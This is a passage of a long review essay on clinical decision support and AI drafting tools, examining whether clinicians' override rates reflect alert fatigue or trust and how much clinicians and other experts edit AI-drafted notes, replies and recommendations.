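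### Wrong alert, wrong moment, wrong person

Clinicians may override an alert because it is bad, even when they aren't tired. Wright, McEvoy and colleagues (2019), in *Structured override reasons for drug-drug interaction alerts in electronic health records*, found that many override reasons were that the alert was inaccurate. Others shifted responsibility to someone else, who often could not see the reason. These reasons are weak evidence about any single override, since a hurried doctor may pick whichever comes first, but they are consistent with the chart reviews in which most overrides were appropriate.

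Clinicians may also override an alert because it appears at the wrong time or to the wrong person. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes an alert that tells doctors to check a patient's home medicines. It appears if they open that step before the pharmacist has finished the first part. A similar alert, meant for staff admitting a patient to hospital, also appears when an outpatient clinician opens the record. In *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert*, the study of blood-pressure alerts for people with kidney disease, some clinicians wrote that the decision belonged to another physician.

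Useless alerts may not cause fatigue. One hospital clinician interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* said that staff didn't rely on their system's ineffective alerts, "so there's no fatigue involved". The override rate for those alerts was presumably very high.

Hussain and colleagues looked for better alert designs by comparing 22 studies that had checked patients' charts for changes in prescribing after an alert. Prescribers accepted 38.7% of the advice on average when it came in a pop-up that interrupted them, and 61.6% when it came another way. In four of the seven alternatives, the software alerted a pharmacist, who could then advise the prescriber. Involving a pharmacist was the only change that seemed to help. Ranking alerts by risk, adding shortcuts for common corrections and requiring a reason for overriding did not clearly raise acceptance.

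The paper suggests that pharmacists are more polite than pop-ups, spare prescribers some of the detail, and filter out irrelevant alerts. If a pharmacist drops the weak alerts and phones about the rest, acceptance will rise even if the prescriber is just as tired. The studies also came from different hospitals with different alerts, so we can't attribute all of the 23-point gap to design.

Other evidence favors pop-ups. *Modulators Influencing Medication Alert Acceptance*, a review of 60 articles, includes a hospital where acceptance rose after staff sorted interaction alerts by severity, and acceptance also rose for alerts that interrupted the doctor. Interruption might work better than a line of text that nobody notices, and a pharmacist's call might work better than either.

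### What happens when a hospital removes bad alerts

If irrelevant alerts cause fatigue, removing them should help clinicians respond to the remaining alerts. Ancker and colleagues cite a before-and-after study in which pharmacists' override rate fell from 93% to 86% after a hospital retired irrelevant alerts.

But the same fall could happen without any change in behaviour. Suppose pharmacists override 930 of 1,000 alerts (93%) and follow 70. The hospital then removes 500 alerts that they always overrode. They now override 430 of the remaining 500 (86%) and follow the same 70 as before. To show that attention had recovered, the researchers would need to find a lower override rate among the alerts that stayed.

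Removing alerts also doesn't always reduce overriding by much. *Modulators Influencing Medication Alert Acceptance* describes another before-and-after study, in which a hospital suppressed its "intermediate" interaction alerts. Acceptance rose from 2.1% to 3.9%, so doctors still overrode 96% of the remaining alerts. Perhaps those alerts were poor too, or perhaps doctors kept closing alerts out of habit after the worst ones were gone.

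### An AI system that clinicians ignored at first

Most of the alerts discussed so far came from fixed rules. In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) studied AI Consult, which used OpenAI's large language model GPT-4o to check clinicians' work at 15 Penda Health clinics in Nairobi. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis.

The model checked the record as the clinician filled it in. It returned a green tick if it found no concerns, or a yellow bell that the clinician could open or ignore. For a serious problem, it returned a red pop-up that the clinician had to acknowledge before going on. The clinician could then change the plan or leave it, and any change prompted a new check. Penda tracked the "left in red" rate, which is the share of visits in which the last check in any category, such as diagnosis or treatment, was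 still red.

Penda randomly gave about half its clinicians access to the system. For the others, the software ran the same checks without showing the results, which revealed how often visits would end in red if clinicians didn't see the warnings. Most override studies have no such comparison.

At the start, the left-in-red rate was 35 to 40% in both groups, so clinicians who could see the warnings were addressing the flagged problems hardly more often than those who couldn't. After Penda made the system more reliable and began a campaign to encourage its use, the rate fell to 20% in the AI group and stayed at about 40% in the other.

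The authors give three possible reasons for a high rate: clinicians didn't see the warnings, didn't read them, or chose not to act on them. Penda found evidence of problems with both the software and the way people worked:

- The system slowed down as more clinicians used it, so feedback often arrived late. Engineers later cut the average wait to under three seconds.
- Some clinicians wrote up the visit after the patient had already gone to collect medicines, when a warning about the prescription was too late to be convenient.
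- Early in the rollout, red alerts weren't reliably visible. The system issued several for an infant with low oxygen who later died, and it is unclear whether the clinician saw them.

Desensitisation to the new pop-ups probably doesn't explain the rate in the first weeks, because clinicians had hardly had time to get used to them. Frequent false alarms don't explain it well either, because Penda reviewed the red alerts and found them generally good. Technical faults and working habits seem more plausible.

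The campaign included peer coaching, individual feedback and praise for people who used the tool well. Each clinician also received their own left-in-red rate and their rank among peers. The improvement is hard to attribute because Penda changed the software and the incentives at around the same time, and some clinicians may have learned to write notes that the model would not flag.

They seem to have done more than that, though. Independent physicians, who didn't know which clinicians had used the system, found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the AI group during the main study period. In the first month, the reductions were about 6% and 4%, too small to distinguish from chance. How patients said they felt afterwards didn't differ significantly between the groups.

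Clinicians were probably right to ignore some warnings. The reviewing physicians found a treatment error in 68% of visits where the treatment check ended in red, compared with 34% where it ended in green. So in their judgment, roughly a third of the plans that clinicians left in red had no important error. For decisions about tests, the error rate was about 30% whichever colour the system showed, so clinicians apparently lost little by ignoring a red warning.

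The 20% that remained at the end therefore mixes mistakes with reasonable disagreement, and may include some fatigue, which clinicians mentioned in a survey. The clinicians with the highest left-in-red rates also slipped back towards the end of the campaign, and the authors think these clinicians may have disengaged from the tool altogether.

### Do similar override rates point to fatigue?

Ray and colleagues suggest distinguishing fatigue from other causes by comparing override rates across types of alert. A clinician who has stopped paying attention should override all types at about the same rate, so inappropriate overrides would be most common for the type whose alerts are most often right. If clinicians override some types much more than others, they must be telling them apart, and something other than fatigue explains the overrides.

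Ray and colleagues use the example of the outpatient study in which reviewers approved few overrides of drug-interaction alerts. Those alerts had the highest rate of inappropriate overrides but not the highest override rate. Ray and colleagues think doctors may have underestimated them in particular, through misjudgment or because the alerts didn't show how serious an interaction was. If so, making the severity clearer might work better than showing fewer alerts, which could remove some important ones. The example is uncertain, though, because reviewers in a similar study approved most overrides of such alerts.

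The argument is useful against the simplest version of the fatigue explanation, that clinicians close every alert without looking. *Modulators Influencing Medication Alert Acceptance* lists seven studies on whether acceptance varies with the type of alert, and all seven found that it does. In *Alert Override Patterns With a Medication Clinical Decision Support System*, which covers 102,887 alerts in an emergency department, doctors also overrode fewer alerts for the most severely ill patients (57%) than for the least ill (69%). The difference isn't large, but it would be surprising if nobody was paying attention.

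However, selective overriding doesn't rule out fatigue. Doctors can become desensitised to one familiar alert or dismiss it out of habit. *Clinical Decision Support Systems for Drug Allergy Checking* quotes a definition of fatigue as declining responsiveness to "a particular type of alert". A doctor might close a drug interaction warning they see every day without reading it, but still stop at an unfamiliar one about pregnancy. The override rates would then differ because the doctor was tired of the first alert.

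Similar override rates for different types of alert don't prove fatigue either. If 90% of allergy alerts and 90% of interaction alerts are wrong, an attentive doctor will override about 90% of both. In the kidney-alert study where clinicians overrode every alert of both types, reviewers judged most overrides appropriate.

It can also be hard to say whether two override rates are similar, because when doctors override almost every alert, a small difference in override rates can mean a large relative difference in acceptance rates. The allergy review cites a study of two university hospitals in which doctors overrode 92.9% of 2,455 alerts overall and 90.9% of the 1,302 allergy alerts. Those figures imply that doctors overrode 95.1% of the remaining alerts, which concerned drug interactions. Doctors therefore accepted 9.1% of allergy alerts and 4.9% of interaction alerts, so they were nearly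 twice as likely to accept an allergy alert.

A better comparison is between correct and incorrect alerts of the same type. In the log from the Seoul emergency department, doctors heeded correct alerts hardly more often than incorrect ones. Fatigue could explain this, but so could the design, because the alerts appeared as text beside the order and doctors could carry on without responding. Some doctors may have grown tired of the text and others may never have looked at it, but the log didn't record what anyone read.

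## Does a low override rate show that clinicians trust the system?

A low override rate is weak evidence of trust, because clinicians also accept advice that matches what they would have done anyway or that a study protocol tells them to follow. In one study of insulin software at two hospitals, staff at both overruled about 2% of the recommendations. Among the nurses who answered a survey, most at one hospital said they had confidence in the software, but most at the other did not.

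### A 90% adoption rate read as confidence

*Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning* (2023) clearly interprets a low override rate as trust. It reports a 2022 trial, with 16 patients at a Shanghai hospital, of the insulin system whose advice physicians could "adopt" or "reject". Physicians adopted 90.2% of the recommendations, which the authors took as a sign of "a high level of confidence in the algorithm's dosing".

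There are other explanations for the 90.2%. The developers had trained the software partly to imitate the doses in past patients' records, many of which came from the department that later ran the trial. In an earlier test at another hospital, 81% of the software's recommendations changed the dose in the same direction as a specialist panel's recommendations and differed from them by no more than 20%. A physician who did not trust the software and worked out every dose independently might therefore have found most of its recommendations acceptable.

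The trial's protocol also favoured adoption. Patients were to receive the software's doses, and the physician could reject one "if deemed necessary".

In an earlier phase of the project, three endocrinologists reviewed 40 of the software's plans at the bedside, then repeated the exercise at least two weeks later, after working with the system. The share of plans they adopted rose to 77.5%, and the authors likewise inferred a "step-by-step increase of trust". Trust may have increased, but with three doctors and no comparison group, the rise could also mean that they had got used to the software's style of dosing or become less strict.

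The paper has better evidence about attitudes in a questionnaire that 14 physicians completed. They gave the system 4.29 out of 5 for safety, 4.00 for effectiveness and 4.14 for overall satisfaction. These physicians evidently thought well of the system, but the scores don't show that this was why they adopted its doses. The scores would have been worth reporting even if adoption had been 60%.

Most of this also applies to the 2025 trial in which physicians adopted 752 of 760 insulin recommendations. Adoption was higher in that trial, but the rate still doesn't show how much of it was due to trust rather than accurate dosing or a cooperative protocol.

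### Two hospitals with similar logs and different opinions

Amrein, Kachel and colleagues (2014), in *Glucose control in intensive care*, tested an older dosing algorithm called Space GlucoseControl on 40 patients, half in Graz and half in Zurich. A nurse measured the patient's blood sugar and entered it, and the device recommended an insulin rate and a time for the next measurement. Once the nurse confirmed the rate, the device set the pump.

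Users overruled 59 of 3,285 recommendations (1.8%), with no significant difference between the hospitals. The researchers then surveyed the nursing staff, whose answers differed greatly.

| Favourable answers about | Graz | Zurich |
|---|---|---|
| Efficacy | 31 of 33 | 2 of 18 |
| Confidence | 29 of 33 | 6 of 18 |
| Reliability ("complete trust") | 21 of 33 | 2 of 18 |
| Routine use | 23 of 33 | 2 of 18 |

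Patients in Zurich spent 93% of the time in the target range, compared with 83% in Graz, so poor results can't explain the low opinion of the system in Zurich. Amrein and colleagues suspect that the difference in opinion came from training and familiarity. Nurses in Graz had practised one-to-one on virtual patients and already used the same brand of pump. Those in Zurich had shorter training and had to handle an unfamiliar pump alongside their usual one.

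A serious weakness of the survey is that only 18 of the 64 nurses in Zurich (28%) replied. About 70% of the 46 nurses in Graz replied, though the paper gives the number as 31 in one place and 33 in another. Unhappy nurses may have been more likely to reply. But even if all 46 Zurich nurses who didn't reply had felt confident in the device, about a fifth of the staff would still not have said they did.

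A bigger problem for the comparison is that a dedicated study nurse ran the device in Zurich during the day. Many of the confirmations in the Zurich log must have come from this nurse, whose job was to make the study work, while the survey went to the whole nursing staff. We therefore can't conclude that the nurses who disliked the device kept confirming its doses. Still, anyone who estimated the staff's trust from the override rate would have given both hospitals the same score and been badly wrong about at least some of the Zurich nurses.

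In one incident in the study, a nurse had doubts but left the insulin dose unchanged. The patient's blood sugar was 6.5 mmol/L, and the device advised keeping the insulin at 6.4 units an hour and measuring again in four hours. The nurse felt uneasy and measured after 90 minutes. The patient's blood sugar had fallen to 4.5, near the bottom of the target range, but the nurse didn't enter this reading in the device, and the insulin continued at the same rate. At the scheduled time, the patient's blood sugar was 2.1, which is dangerously low.

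The researchers say the device would almost certainly have advised stopping the insulin if the nurse had entered the second reading. An analyst looking only at overrides would have counted the original recommendation as accepted, although the extra blood test suggests the nurse had stopped trusting it.

### Following advice because of protocol, rank or effort

Intensive care nurses overruled software about as rarely in a much larger trial, LOGIC-2. Dubois, Van Herpe and colleagues (2017), in *Software-guided versus nurse-directed blood glucose control in critically ill patients*, randomly assigned 1,550 patients at three Belgian and Dutch hospitals to insulin dosing by nurses alone or by nurses using software called LOGIC-Insulin. Nurses in the software group made 240 minor overrules (changes of less than one unit an hour) and 147 major ones, together less than 2% of about 20,900 recommendations.

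Dubois and colleagues interpret this figure as "high protocol compliance", which is a more careful reading than trust. They needed compliance, because otherwise the trial would have measured the nurses' dosing as well as the software's. Researchers running such trials have good reason to encourage staff to follow the advice, so low override rates in trials may not carry over to ordinary use.

The advice was also good. Patients in the software group spent a median of 67% of the time in the target range, compared with 47% in the other group, and severe low blood sugar was no more common. Nurses may have trusted the software because they saw it working, but even nurses who checked every dose would have had little reason to overrule it.

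Only 14 of the 147 major overrules were justified, and only two of those were made to avoid low blood sugar. Whether the nurses judged the software well depends on how many bad recommendations they let through. If there were 20 bad recommendations in total, the nurses caught 70% of them and made 133 unnecessary changes among thousands of good recommendations. If there were 1,400, they caught 1%. The other 133 overrules suggest that some nurses were not passive and were willing to depart from the software without a strong reason.

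The override rate may also miss some distrust. For 80 of the 777 patients in the software group, staff left the software unused for more than eight hours. Many of these gaps may have had practical reasons, such as an operation. But a nurse who has lost faith in a program may stop opening it, and that produces no overrides.

Rank could also keep overrides low. In both intensive care studies, a nurse usually confirmed the dose, and doctors at the same hospital ran the study. A nurse who overruled the device was going against a plan that senior colleagues had approved. Physicians in the Shanghai trial were in a similar position because their own department had helped develop the software. None of these studies tested whether rank affected decisions, so this is only a plausible explanation.

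Nurses may also accept recommendations to save effort, but this fits only part of the evidence. Working out an insulin rate is difficult when a patient's nutrition and medicines keep changing, so a nurse who doubts a recommended 6.4 units an hour will find it easier to confirm that rate than to work out a better one. However, the software also added work. In LOGIC-2, nurses took about ten blood samples a day per patient with the software and eight without it. Nurses in Graz and Zurich also kept closely to the device's sampling times, although most of them thought it increased their workload. Nurses trying to save effort would have skipped some of those tests, so following a protocol seems a better explanation for the sampling.

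### Studies that measure trust and acceptance separately

In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses, 2026), 59 nurses and 9 physicians each judged AI advice on 21 fictional patients. Ten of the recommendations were correct and 11 were deliberately wrong. For each patient, participants accepted or rejected the advice, then rated from 1 to 7 how much they trusted it, how transparent they found it, and how likely they were to act on it. The researchers averaged the three ratings into a trust score. Participants then learned whether the advice had been right, and gained or lost points.

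Participants trusted wrong advice less than correct advice, by 0.77 points after adjustment for other factors. They still accepted half of the wrong recommendations (374 of 748), compared with about 84% of the correct ones. Participants failed to record 50 decisions, most likely because they ran out of time, and Choudhury and colleagues counted these as rejections. Without them, participants accepted 52% of the wrong advice.

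These averages don't prove that people accept advice they don't trust. Suppose half the participants trusted a wrong recommendation and accepted it, while the other half distrusted and rejected it. Average trust would be lower than for correct advice and acceptance would be 50%, even though nobody had accepted advice they distrusted. To rule this out, the researchers would need to check whether the same person gave a recommendation a low trust score and then accepted it, which they acknowledge they didn't do.

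The trust score also includes a question about acting on the advice, so it partly measures intended reliance. The participants came from a paid online panel, and nobody checked their professional licences. Most were nurses, who may rarely have to choose between diagnoses on their own, and their decisions affected no real patients.

The more useful finding may be that participants kept accepting wrong advice after repeated feedback. By the later cases, attentive participants knew that the software was wrong about half the time. In one of the two sets of patients, average trust fell from 5.04 for the first case to 3.21 for the last. In the other, it ended at 4.32, not far below where it started. Yet at least one person accepted every wrong recommendation in both sets. Some participants probably had no better diagnosis, which is a reason to accept advice even from software they had learned to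 doubt.

Choudhury and colleagues contrast their results with a study of 223 dermatologists, who relied more on correct AI advice than on wrong advice but mostly preferred their own judgment. Specialists looking at images from their own field can form an independent view, so they may find it easier to reject the AI's advice. If so, the same level of trust would produce a lower override rate among people with less expertise.

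A recent randomised study varied where doctors thought the advice came from. According to a news report, *Doctors Trust AI Consultation Advice as Much as Human Advice, Study Finds* (2026), internal medicine faculty rated AI-generated consultation advice as highly as advice from human specialists, and adopted the recommendations at nearly identical rates whichever source they believed had produced them.

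The result could mean that doctors have come to trust an AI system as much as a specialist, as the headline suggests, or that they ignored the source and judged each piece of advice on its content. In the second case, their adoption rate would show only how good the advice seemed, not their attitude to AI. The study is evidence against the idea that doctors defer to a recommendation because it comes from a computer, since that should have produced higher adoption under the AI label. It is also evidence against a general aversion to AI among these doctors.

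Interviews suggest that distrust can lead clinicians to spend more time reading. *Implementation Evaluation of an AI Scribing Tool in the Ambulatory Setting* reports interviews with physicians who used software that listens to an appointment and writes the medical note. Their views ranged from complete scepticism to near-complete trust, and most said they trusted the tool but checked its work. Several said the risk of errors made them spend so long reviewing notes that they saved less time than they had hoped. One physician assumed the tool was accurate for appointments in languages that the physician didn't speak. That physician could have an edit rate of zero, but so could a suspicious one who reads each note line by line and finds nothing wrong.

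### Legal pressure to agree

Doctors may also accept AI advice because they fear a lawsuit if they reject it and the patient comes to harm. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026), an article on the news site Axios, describes experiments in which mock jurors decided malpractice cases. In one case, a radiologist missed a bleed on a brain scan and the patient suffered irreversible damage. When AI software had flagged the bleed, 72.9% of jurors sided with the patient. When the software had missed it too, about half did, according to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025). In a second case, the patient died from a missed lung cancer, and 78.7% of jurors sided with the patient when the software had spotted the cancer, a larger share than when it had not.

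Agreeing with the software therefore protected the radiologist even when both were wrong. A radiologist who knew this would have a reason to call a patient back even if the AI alert seemed mistaken. Michael Bernstein, who led the research, worries that doctors will order unnecessary scans for this reason. Those scans would count as accepted alerts, so a hospital could see a high acceptance rate and mistake a defensive habit for trust.

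The jurors heard only about cases in which the radiologist had missed something and the patient was seriously harmed, so the experiments don't show how jurors would treat a radiologist who followed a false alarm and put a healthy patient through a biopsy. They also don't show that real doctors change their decisions because of what juries might do. This area has few legal precedents, so doctors may not know what to expect.

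Legal pressure also seems to depend on the kind of advice. In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) asked participants in the United States and Germany to judge the decision of a doctor whose cancer patient was harmed by her chemotherapy. The hospital's AI system had recommended either the standard dose or an unusual one, and the doctor had either accepted or rejected the recommendation. Participants rated how reasonable the decision was on a scale from 1 to 7. German physicians also took part because German courts rely heavily on medical experts, while American juries are made up of laypeople.

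| AI advice and doctor's response | US public | German public | German physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose, accepted | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard dose, rejected | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |
| Unusual dose, accepted | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Unusual dose, rejected | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |

All three groups thought it less reasonable to reject standard advice than to accept it. For unusual advice, they judged acceptance and rejection about equally reasonable. The test for "about equal" was fairly loose, since it allowed a difference of up to half a standard deviation. That was roughly 0.8 points among the American participants, which is larger than the gap for standard advice. The American results match those of an earlier experiment with 2,000 adults that used the same story (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021, *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*).

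These results limit what legal pressure can explain about low override rates. A doctor who rejects standard advice is also departing from normal practice, and would have to justify that even without the software. Most insulin recommendations are probably standard, because the systems aim for ordinary doses. When the advice is unusual, a doctor has no clear legal reason to accept it, and a mistake by the software might do the most damage in these cases.

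Doctors can also fear liability for following AI. Bettelheim reports that in November 2026 the American Medical Association called for laws to protect clinicians when AI products harm patients. The same article cites Johns Hopkins researchers who found that people held physicians more liable than the companies that sold the software or the hospitals that adopted it. Doctors who expect to be blamed for the software's mistakes have a reason to check its output, so fear of lawsuits could raise the correction rate in some settings.

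Doctors may feel less pressure to agree with the AI if they can show that they worked independently. In another mock-jury experiment, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, the radiologist again rejected a correct AI alert about a brain bleed. Some jurors read that the radiologist had looked at the scan once, with the AI result visible, while others read that the radiologist had looked first without the AI result and then again with it. Jurors were more likely to side with the patient when the radiologist had looked only once. They were also less inclined to blame the radiologist when told how often the software makes mistakes, according to Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*. A hospital could therefore see more overrides after changing its procedures, even if its doctors' trust in the software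 hadn't changed.

### What researchers would have to measure

Before researchers call a low override rate trust, they need to ask clinicians how much they trust that particular system. Asking about general attitudes is not enough, because in the study by Choudhury and colleagues, participants' initial trust in AI had no clear association with their trust in the individual recommendations. Asking directly is feasible even with busy doctors. For *When Do Physicians Trust AI?*, Kim, Ryan and colleagues (2026) surveyed 420 American physicians about their confidence in AI advice for fictional patients. The questions should measure trust separately from the intention to act on the advice, because otherwise trust and acceptance will be related by definition.

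Researchers also need to know what the clinician would have done without the advice. Suppose physicians write down an insulin dose before they see the software's, and the two match in 85 of 100 cases. In the other 15, they switch to the software's dose 8 times and keep their own 7 times. The acceptance rate is 93%, but the software changed the decision in only 8 cases. If physicians who reported more trust switched more often, that would be reasonable evidence that trust affected their decisions. If physicians switched equally often regardless of how much they trusted the system, protocol or deference would be a better guess.

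This comparison works only if physicians are free to refuse. They should be able to change a dose without extra paperwork or a conversation with the head of the trial, and the researchers should count how often physicians avoided the software as well as how often they overruled it. Even then, clinicians may trust only part of a recommendation. Choudhury and colleagues cite research in which intensive care clinicians followed some parts of an AI treatment plan, rejected others or waited before acting, which a log with only "adopt" and "reject" can't record.

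## How much do publishers change AI drafts before releasing them?

Publishers approve most AI recommendations unchanged, make small changes to most AI-written visit notes, and ignore most drafted replies to patients. When they keep a drafted reply, they often change little of it. These edit rates are low partly because people choose which drafts to use. A change of one or two words can also be the most important edit in a text.

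### Recommendations that an expert approves

In Ghana, agricultural extension officers advise small farmers on pests and crop diseases. *Pezego-HITL* (Li, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes software that drafts this advice with a large language model, checks it against a database of registered pesticides, and sends it to a local officer, who can approve or modify it before the farmer gets it. During training sessions, officers reviewed 135 recommendations. They approved 102 unchanged and edited another 14 without changing the farming advice. Li and colleagues count these 116 (85.9%) as accepted and conclude that the core recommendations are "highly reliable".

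Officers made substantive changes to the other 19, altering a median of 38.8% of the words. An analyst could therefore report an edit rate of 14% (recommendations with substantive changes), 24% (recommendations with any change) or about 5% (share of words edited across all 135 recommendations). The changes were often important, since 16 of the 19 concerned the choice or dose of a pesticide. Some only added a local brand name, but others gave the exact dilution, which a farmer needs to mix the chemical safely.

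The acceptance rate can't show that the advice was reliable, because the study defined a recommendation as correct if the officers accepted it. A wrong dose that an officer accepted would have counted as correct. The researchers then used the officers' decisions to test an automated judge. The judge flagged 18 recommendations, 16 of which officers had modified. The study counts the other two as false alarms, though they could be mistakes that the officers missed. The software also stores approved advice and reuses it in similar cases, so an error that one officer approves could recur.

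Experts approved answers from a healthcare chatbot at a similar rate over 24 weeks, according to *Learnings from a Large-Scale Deployment of an LLM-Powered Expert-in-the-Loop Healthcare Chatbot* (2024). They marked 76% of its 1,797 answers as accurate and complete and 18% as inaccurate or incomplete, leaving about 6% with neither verdict. They made factual corrections more often to medical answers (7.8%) than to logistical ones (2.1%). Many of the medical corrections reflected an individual expert's preferences, so a correction doesn't always mean the chatbot was wrong.

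In *Editing with AI* (2025), a study of how doctors refine AI answers to patients' questions, most answers were also "good enough". The researchers thought this might tempt doctors to skip a detailed review. If so, doctors could correct an accurate system less often both because it makes fewer errors and because they check it less.

### Visit notes

Doctors edit most of the notes that AI scribes draft from their appointments, but often only lightly. Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, studied 31 physicians at the University of California, Davis, who volunteered to try a scribe for two months in 2024. The median edit rate was 9.0% of words. Physicians left 143 of 960 notes (14.9%) untouched.

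Those 960 notes are only 13% of the 7,545 that the physicians produced with the scribe. The vendor couldn't supply the measure for the rest because of technical problems. Family practice and internal medicine account for 97% of the 960, so the 9% describes general medicine better than specialist care. In the 21 notes from ear, nose and throat doctors, the median was 34.4%. Individual physicians' averages ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%.

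The vendor calculated the rate by dividing the number of words a physician inserted, deleted or substituted by the length of the finished note. Taylor and colleagues describe the result as the percentage of AI-generated words changed, which isn't quite what it measures. If a physician keeps every word of a 200-word draft and adds 50 words about something the software missed, the edit rate is 50 out of 250, or 20%, although no AI-generated word has changed. If the physician instead cuts 50 words from the same draft, the rate is 50 out of 150, or 33%.

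The physicians also assessed 356 draft notes and had no concerns about the quality of 68% of them. If those notes were typical, physicians must have edited many drafts in which they saw nothing wrong, perhaps to add detail or suit their own style. Taylor and colleagues use the edit rate as a secondary indicator of note quality, but they also propose tracking unedited notes to detect changes in physicians' vigilance. A rise in unedited notes could mean that the software has improved or that physicians are checking drafts less carefully.

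Clinicians don't seem to edit mainly for style, though. In *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026) classified 713 edited passages in 200 notes from the University of California, Irvine. A passage could fall into several categories.

| What the edit concerned | Share of edited passages |
|---|---|
| Tests, procedures and orders | 40.0% |
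| Symptoms | 30.3% |
| Medication | 27.3% |
| Diagnosis | 25.9% |
| Terminology | 11.6% |
| Language style | 7.2% |

Guo and colleagues sampled only notes that clinicians had edited, so the table doesn't show how often clinicians edit. They also didn't check whether the draft or the clinician was right. But the results are good evidence against dismissing edits to notes as polishing.

A much larger collection suggests that clinicians tend to remove and add whole sentences. In the 62,811 note sections analysed for *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation* (2026), clinicians deleted about 216,000 sentences, added 166,000 and replaced 53,000. That averages more than three deletions and two additions per section, but these figures aren't comparable with the 9% at Davis. The researchers excluded sections with no clinician text, which could have removed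 some of the heaviest edits, because a clinician who deletes an entire AI-written section may leave nothing behind.

### Replies to patients and people in crisis

Clinicians have used drafted replies much less than drafted notes. *Artificial Intelligence–Generated Draft Replies to Patient Inbox Messages*, which reports on Stanford's 2023 pilot, called the 20% average use of drafts "notable adoption". In a New York University study of more than 55,000 patient messages from October 2023 to August 2024, clinicians chose "Start with Draft" in 19.4% of cases where the software showed a draft. NYU Tandon's *New research reveals uptake of AI-powered messaging in healthcare settings* treats a nearly identical figure as evidence that clinicians remain hesitant.

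Neither reading is justified unless we know how many drafts were worth using. If 20% of drafts suit the message, a 20% use rate could be exactly right.

Other early pilots had rates of draft use on both sides of 20%. Hu, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses*, list one pilot with a rate of 12% and another in which the rate rose from 17.5% to 35.8%. The second pilot had added nurses by the time the rate reached 35.8%, so the rise may not mean that the same people changed their behaviour. Clinicians in that pilot used only 2.6% of drafts with minimal or no edits. Light editing is not typical of every message tool, and *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* describes a near-universal need for edits in real-world pilots.

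Clinicians may also discard most of a draft after choosing to start from it. At the Dutch hospital in Groningen discussed earlier, physicians discarded most of the text in 302 of the 529 drafts they started from. Bootsma-Robroeks and colleagues suggest that some physicians may have opened the draft by accident when they wanted a blank reply. If clinicians at New York University discarded text at the same rate, only about 8% of the drafts they saw contributed much to a reply.

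In the other 227 Groningen replies, physicians used a median of 86% of the draft's words. An analyst who looked only at these replies would conclude that physicians barely edit AI drafts.

Counsellors at a crisis hotline in India use a tool that drafts a message only when they ask for one. In *Benefits and Barriers to Human-AI Teaming for Crisis Counseling*, Pham, Swaminathan and colleagues (2026) collected 94,209 messages that 108 counsellors sent while using it, and analysed the 27,778 that the counsellors had substantially edited. The researchers' description suggests that the remaining 70.5% includes messages for which counsellors rejected the draft, so the share sent almost unchanged is probably smaller.

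The paper doesn't separate those two groups. The share of used drafts that counsellors sent with little or no change would be 70.5% if they rejected none, and 63% (about 46,000 of 74,000) if they rejected 20,000.

Pham and colleagues describe "near-universal clinician acceptance", mainly because 98% of the 56 counsellors who answered a survey found the tool helpful. They add that acceptance alone doesn't show that a tool is safe to deploy. In interviews, 13 of 20 counsellors said they systematically edited its drafts. That doesn't necessarily conflict with the logs, since the interviewees included people who rarely used the tool, but it is a reason not to use people's own reports to estimate how much they edit.

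When counsellors did edit a draft substantially, they removed a question in more than half of cases and an expression of empathy in about a third. Some counsellors removed early questions to let the client guide the conversation. Such an edit changes how the conversation goes, even if every statement in the draft was true.

### Why used drafts need little editing

People who can ignore a draft will mostly use the ones they like, so the edit rate for used drafts can be low even if most drafts are poor. Editing a bad draft can take longer than writing a reply from scratch. In Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients*, the family physician Tim Burdick guesses that doctors would benefit substantially only if they had to edit less than 30% of a draft.

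Suppose a clinic's software writes 1,000 drafts of equal length, and doctors follow Burdick's threshold exactly.

| Share of words that need changing | Number of drafts | What the doctors do |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 200 | Edit and send the draft |
| 40% | 300 | Write their own reply |
| 80% | 500 | Write their own reply |

The average draft needs changes to 54% of its words. The doctors reject 80% of the drafts, but they change only 10% of the text in the drafts they use. A vendor could truthfully advertise that doctors keep 90% of the text.

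The edit rate can also rise when the software improves. Suppose that after an update, the 300 middling drafts need changes to only 25% of their words. Doctors now use those drafts too, so the edit rate for used drafts rises from 10% to 19%, even though the drafts are better and the doctors are no more careful than before.

There is direct evidence of this kind of selection at Stanford. Chen, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages*, used an AI checker to look for errors in 1,570 drafted replies, of which clinicians had used 132 (8.4%). The checker found 0.27 errors per draft in the used replies and 0.69 in the discarded ones. Clinicians therefore seem to have chosen better drafts, although the checker's error labels exactly matched a physician's in only half of 100 test messages.

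Chen and colleagues also suspect that clinicians reject drafts with obvious faults, such as the wrong patient's name, and let subtler ones through. Some omissions were relatively more common in used drafts, including failures to tell a patient to seek more urgent care. But the largest difference was 1.1 percentage points, or at most one or two of the 132 drafts. The idea is plausible but needs the tests with known errors that the next section covers.

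Selection can also distort comparisons between groups of doctors. The table uses the Groningen figures for five specialties. "Kept" means the physician kept more than about a tenth of the draft. The last column combines the two before it.

| Specialty | Replies | Started from the draft | Kept, of those started | Kept, of all replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurology | 77 | 95% | 63% | 60% |
| Nephrology | 68 | 44% | 67% | 29% |
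| Gynaecology | 108 | 69% | 27% | 19% |
| Gastroenterology | 168 | 30% | 50% | 15% |
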